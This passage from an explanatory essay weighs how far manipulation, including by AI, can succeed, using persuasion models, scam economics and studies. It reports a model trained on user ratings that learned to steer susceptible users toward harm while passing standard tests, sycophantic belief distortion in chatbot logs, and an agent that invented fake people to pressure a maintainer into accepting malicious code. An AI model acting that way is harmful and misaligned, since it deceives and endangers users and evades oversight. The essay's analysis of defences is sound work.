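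Computation also limits intelligence. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can both keep regret low and run quickly on every large version of their problem. This limit applies to a superintelligence too, but it concerns the hardest cases, and persuading one person to sign a form may not be one of them.

### Learners who hide what they want

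A target who conceals his preferences is harder to steer. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies two players who repeatedly play the same game. One, the optimizer, tries to steer the other, the learner, towards the best outcome the optimizer could secure by committing to a fixed strategy. The optimizer doesn't know what the learner wants, only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always chosen the single best action.

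Zhang and colleagues prove that no steering method works against every no-regret learner. They construct two games in which the optimizer's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. For any method the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it does well in one game but falls short by a constant amount per round in the other. The obstacle is finding out what the learner wants, because an optimizer that knew this could steer the learner in both games.

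Steering becomes possible again if the optimizer knows something about how the learner changes its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, each player has two options, and the learner always shifts towards whichever would have done better in the last round. The optimizer tries a strategy and sees which way the learner moves. Each trial halves the range that can contain the tipping point, where the learner's direction changes, so ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The optimizer then settles slightly to the safe side of that point. It needs only local response knowledge, in this case the direction of each response.

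The impossibility result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular person is safe from manipulation. The learner that defeats the optimizer has to conceal its preferences in just the right way, and most people reveal theirs freely. But the result does show that feedback alone can't guarantee successful manipulation without assumptions about how the target responds.

Money can also draw out hidden preferences. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) let a mediator pay players and recommend actions to them. The mediator can then learn what the players want and steer them towards the outcome it prefers. Over T rounds, the average shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) and the average payment roughly as 1/T^(1/8). Again leaving constants aside, it would take 100 million rounds to bring the average payment down to a tenth. The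 method also assumes that what players learn in one context the mediator sets up doesn't affect how they behave in another, but a person tested under one pretext would probably remember it under the next.

### When the target can leave

In AI-box games, the gatekeeper can't leave early, but the teacher can hang up at any time, perhaps because he has noticed what the swindler is doing. If he has a 5% chance of leaving on each turn and she needs 20 turns, the chance that he stays to the end is about 36% (0.95^20). Her chance of success can't be higher than that, however well she uses each turn.

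Better prediction helps the manipulator by letting her finish sooner. Suppose that, in the earlier model of feedback, she tries to close the whole remaining distance with each push, and falls short or overshoots only because she misjudges how strongly the target responds. The table shows the largest such error she can make and still close 99% of the distance in the turns available.

| Turns available | Largest error in predicting his response | Chance that he is still there |
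|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 77% |
| 10 | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 79% | 36% |

A swindler who can predict a target's response to within 10% needs two turns and will lose the target one time in ten. If the predictions are off by 79%, the swindler needs 20 turns and will lose the target nearly two times in three. Unpredictability therefore gives people some protection even against a manipulator who uses feedback, because it makes the manipulation take longer.

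However, a charming manipulator may be able to lower the 5%. Leaving limits every manipulator only if, like the refusal in advance, it doesn't depend on what the manipulator says. The teacher could, for example, end every sales call after ten minutes. A real deadline also limits every manipulator, because nobody can correct a mistaken argument after a committee has voted. A fraudster who invents a deadline to hurry her target also gives up some chances to correct her mistakes.

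### One-time decisions

When someone makes a decision only once, the manipulator gets no second attempt. Suppose the prosecutor wrongly thinks that the judge will convict if she is 45% sure of guilt, and designs his investigation to leave her 45% sure. She needs to be 50% sure, so she never convicts. If he aims too high, at 60%, she convicts in 50% of cases, compared with 60% of cases if he had aimed at exactly 50%. He should therefore aim a little high. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) examines how well a sender does when the sender knows the listener's preferences only to within a small range. In this example, a small range does little harm. If the prosecutor knows that the judge's threshold is between 48% and 52%, he can aim for 52% and be sure of a conviction rate of about 58%.

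Larger gaps in knowledge reduce a manipulator's success much more. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender with one chance to get a listener to accept an offer. If she knows nothing about his preferences, no plan does well against all the preferences he might have. If she knows only how he ranks the possibilities, for example that he prefers better funds to worse ones, she can guarantee a success rate within about 37 percentage points of what full knowledge would give her. If full knowledge would let her succeed 80% of the time, she can still guarantee at least about 43%.

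Almost everyone prefers better funds to worse ones, so the swindler can know how the teacher would rank them without any personal data. That is enough to support the weak claim about manipulation, but a guarantee of 43% is far below success nearly every time. To get closer, she must either predict the teacher's threshold or test it first. She might ask for £50 before asking for his savings, which turns one decision into several. What he says before signing also gives her feedback, even if he will sign only once.

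### Outside advice

Access to independent advice can weaken a manipulator even if nobody uses it. Suppose the judge can order her own test, which always reveals the truth, but ordering it is a tenth as bad for her as a wrong verdict. If the prosecutor leaves her 50% sure of guilt, she will order the test. He can avoid it only by leaving her at least 90% sure when he wants a conviction, so his conviction rate falls from 60% to 33% (0.3 ÷ 0.9). She never orders the test, because his evidence leaves her sure enough that it isn't worthwhile. Kamenica describes a similar general result by Matyskova, that the listener's option to gather more information never helps the sender but can help or harm the listener.

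Real advisers are less accurate than the judge's test, but they also interrupt the manipulator's feedback. The swindler can't hear what the teacher's daughter says against the fund, so she has to predict the daughter's objections and prepare the teacher for them. An AI that could read the daughter's messages would lose much less feedback, so advice protects people best when it comes from someone the AI can neither observe nor influence.

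## Must the manipulator succeed with a chosen person, or only with someone?

So far the swindler has wanted to manipulate only the retired teacher. Most swindlers don't care whose savings they get. If the teacher hangs up, the swindler can call the next number on her list.

If she calls 300 people and each independently has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one person, and she doesn't need to know in advance who it will be. If she needs the teacher in particular, her chance is only 1%.

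We can also infer little about him from her success with strangers. Like the averages in persuasion trials, the 1% could mean that everybody has a small chance of giving in on any call, or that one person in 100 always gives in and the other 99 never do. In both cases, if she calls 300 strangers, the chance that at least one gives in is about 95%.

### Shared training, warnings and second signatures

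The 95% depends on the targets responding independently. Suppose the targets are 300 bank clerks who can each approve a transfer, and they all took the same fraud course. There is a 90% chance that the course covered the swindler's trick, and then nobody falls for it. If it didn't, each clerk has a 10% chance of falling for it. Each clerk's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one gives in drops to about 10%, because all of them resist whenever the course covered the trick. When it didn't, about 30 clerks give in. If the swindler needed 20 of them, the shared training would therefore raise her chance from less than one in a billion to about 10%.

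Clerks can also warn each other. If the swindler calls them one at a time, and each refusal has a 5% chance of triggering an alert that stops everyone else from giving in, she succeeds only about 17% of the time. An AI might avoid this by talking to all 300 at once, so that any warning would come too late.

The arithmetic changes again if every transfer needs two signatures.

| What the manipulator needs | Chance of success |
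|---|---|
| One named clerk | 1% |
| Any one of 300 clerks | 95% |
| Any one of 300, with the shared course | 10% |
| Any one of 300, with warnings | 17% |
| Two named clerks | 0.01% |
| Both clerks in any of 150 fixed pairs | 1.5% |
| Any two of 300 clerks | 80% |

Requiring a second signature protects the bank well if the bank decides who must give it, but poorly if the swindler can look for any two willing clerks. The second clerk also has to decide independently. If the second clerk in each pair signs half the time just because the first has signed, the swindler's chance of getting both signatures from at least one of 150 pairs rises from 1.5% to 53%.

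### Letting the victims identify themselves

A swindler who rings everybody can spend weeks on people who will refuse in the end. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that so many scam emails tell an absurd story because it puts these people off early. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named other West African countries, even though many people already associated Nigeria with this fraud.

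Herley's explanation is that sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. The scammer wastes time on people who reply and later realise what is happening. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start.

Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, makes $2,000 from each victim and wastes $20 of work on everyone else who replies. A believable email draws replies from 80 people who would pay and 20,000 who wouldn't, so the scammer loses $240,000. An absurd email draws replies from 40 people who would pay and 500 who wouldn't, so the scammer makes $70,000.

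The scammer hasn't predicted how any particular person will behave. The email is a test that costs little to send, and people select themselves by replying. However, Herley's account is an economic model, and he did not compare the profits from different wordings.

Selection also has limits in this model. If a failed attempt costs C and a successful one gains G, approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would give in is greater than:

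C ÷ (G + C)

When victims are rarer than this, the scammer has to pick them out accurately, and can learn to do so only by finding many of them. Herley works through a case in which the attacker ranks a random victim above a random non-victim 90% of the time and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten would give in, the most profitable strategy catches about 8% of the population. If only one in 100 would, it catches 0.34%, so a tenfold drop in potential victims reduces actual victims 24-fold.

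People are safer still if they have different weaknesses. In the same example, the attacker reaches 34% of potential victims when they all share one weakness, but only 2% when they are divided equally among 20 weaknesses that each need a separate attack. Even if each person is vulnerable to some message, a manipulator who has to pay for every attempt might leave nearly all of them alone.

AI could remove much of this protection by making attempts cheap. If each failure costs $20 and each success earns $2,000, approaching everyone is profitable only if at least about 1% of people would give in. If an AI could handle the correspondence for two cents, one in 100,000 would be enough. The believable email would then make about twice as much as the absurd one, so AI scammers may have less reason to sound ridiculous. But Herley assumes that internet attackers run almost no risk of being caught.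 If its developers could switch the AI off, a single report might end all its attempts.

### A model that learned whom to mislead

An AI may also learn to pick out susceptible people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approving ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use. Some users, called "gameable", rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them to give in, while the others rated it highly for sound advice.

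Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. The researchers showed this with two users who differed only in how the text described their character. Treating the groups differently earned the best ratings, and to do so the model only had to guess which group a user belonged to, not predict what the user would say or do next.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A reviewer who read 50 of its conversations, chosen at random, would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user (0.98^50).

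But another language model played the users, and the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the gameable users' descriptions. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on those hints, but real people may be harder to tell apart. The gameable users also already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot only had to agree with them. In another setting, where users were undecided about doing something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers describe that setting as unrealistic because the users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the chatbot more highly.

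### How often do real chatbots mislead people?

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The table compares their results with two estimates of psychosis among chatbot users or psychiatric patients.

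| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | Claude conversations | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | Claude conversations | 0.018% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% |
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Mental-health patients over three years | 0.013% |

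These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't return to the same conversation to say so. The classifier also made mistakes, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

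The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If someone had 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.048% chance of distorting a belief, the chance of at least one distortion would be about 21%. But the conversations are unlikely to be independent. If a few vulnerable people account for most of the cases, as seems likely, nearly everyone else faces a much smaller risk.

In most of these cases nobody chose the belief in advance, so they don't count as steering in the sense used here. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and most of those users were looking for agreement. The study is good evidence that some people are easily led further in the direction they are already going, but it doesn't show how many of them an AI could lead in a different direction. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average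 to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so training a chatbot on such ratings could encourage the behaviour that Williams and colleagues saw in simulation.

### Delusions and the problem of cause

The most serious reports concern people who develop delusions while using chatbots. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Seventeen were having their first psychotic episode. However, the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

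Neither the 28 nor the 0.013% measures the risk to chatbot users. Many of the 215,712 patients may never have used a chatbot, and doctors who didn't ask about chatbots would have missed cases. The data also exclude people who never sought treatment.

The cause is also unclear, because someone may turn to a chatbot to talk about a delusion that has already begun. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that current evidence cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

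The weekly figure for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, converts it to 560,000 people a week. But OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause, and some people have these conditions in any week, with or without a chatbot. OpenAI also accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Bergson and colleagues suggest that their rate agrees with OpenAI's figures, but the two measure such different things that the agreement means little.

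To separate cause from coincidence, a company could give a random half of consenting users a version of its chatbot that agrees less readily with implausible beliefs, then compare psychiatric diagnoses in the two halves. If 13 in 100,000 users became worse with the ordinary version and half as many with the other, the company would need about 360,000 users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest chatbots have more than enough users for this.

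### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave AI agents a difficult computer-security exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried in July 2026 to get harmful code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent needed approval from someone in charge of the project, so it researched the volunteers who maintained it and invented several people to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

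The agent could learn about the maintainer, respond to objections and supply false supporters, and it still failed. But one refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would fail, since an agent that succeeded half the time would often fail on its first attempt. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI also doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people were real.

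The maintainer was the right person to ask that day, but a manipulator who only wanted harmful code in some widely used program could have moved on to another project. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning against approvals that depend on one person's judgement. Requiring a second, independent reviewer would help, and so would letting fewer people approve something dangerous alone. If each of these people has a 1% chance of giving in, cutting their number from 300 to ten lowers the manipulator's chance of persuading at least one of them from 95% to about 10%.

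These precautions work only while each person is unlikely to give in. If a superintelligence could persuade any given person nine times in ten, it would get both signatures from two named people 81% of the time. The scam victims and the misled chatbot users don't show that such an ability is possible, because they are the people on whom much weaker persuasion happened to work.
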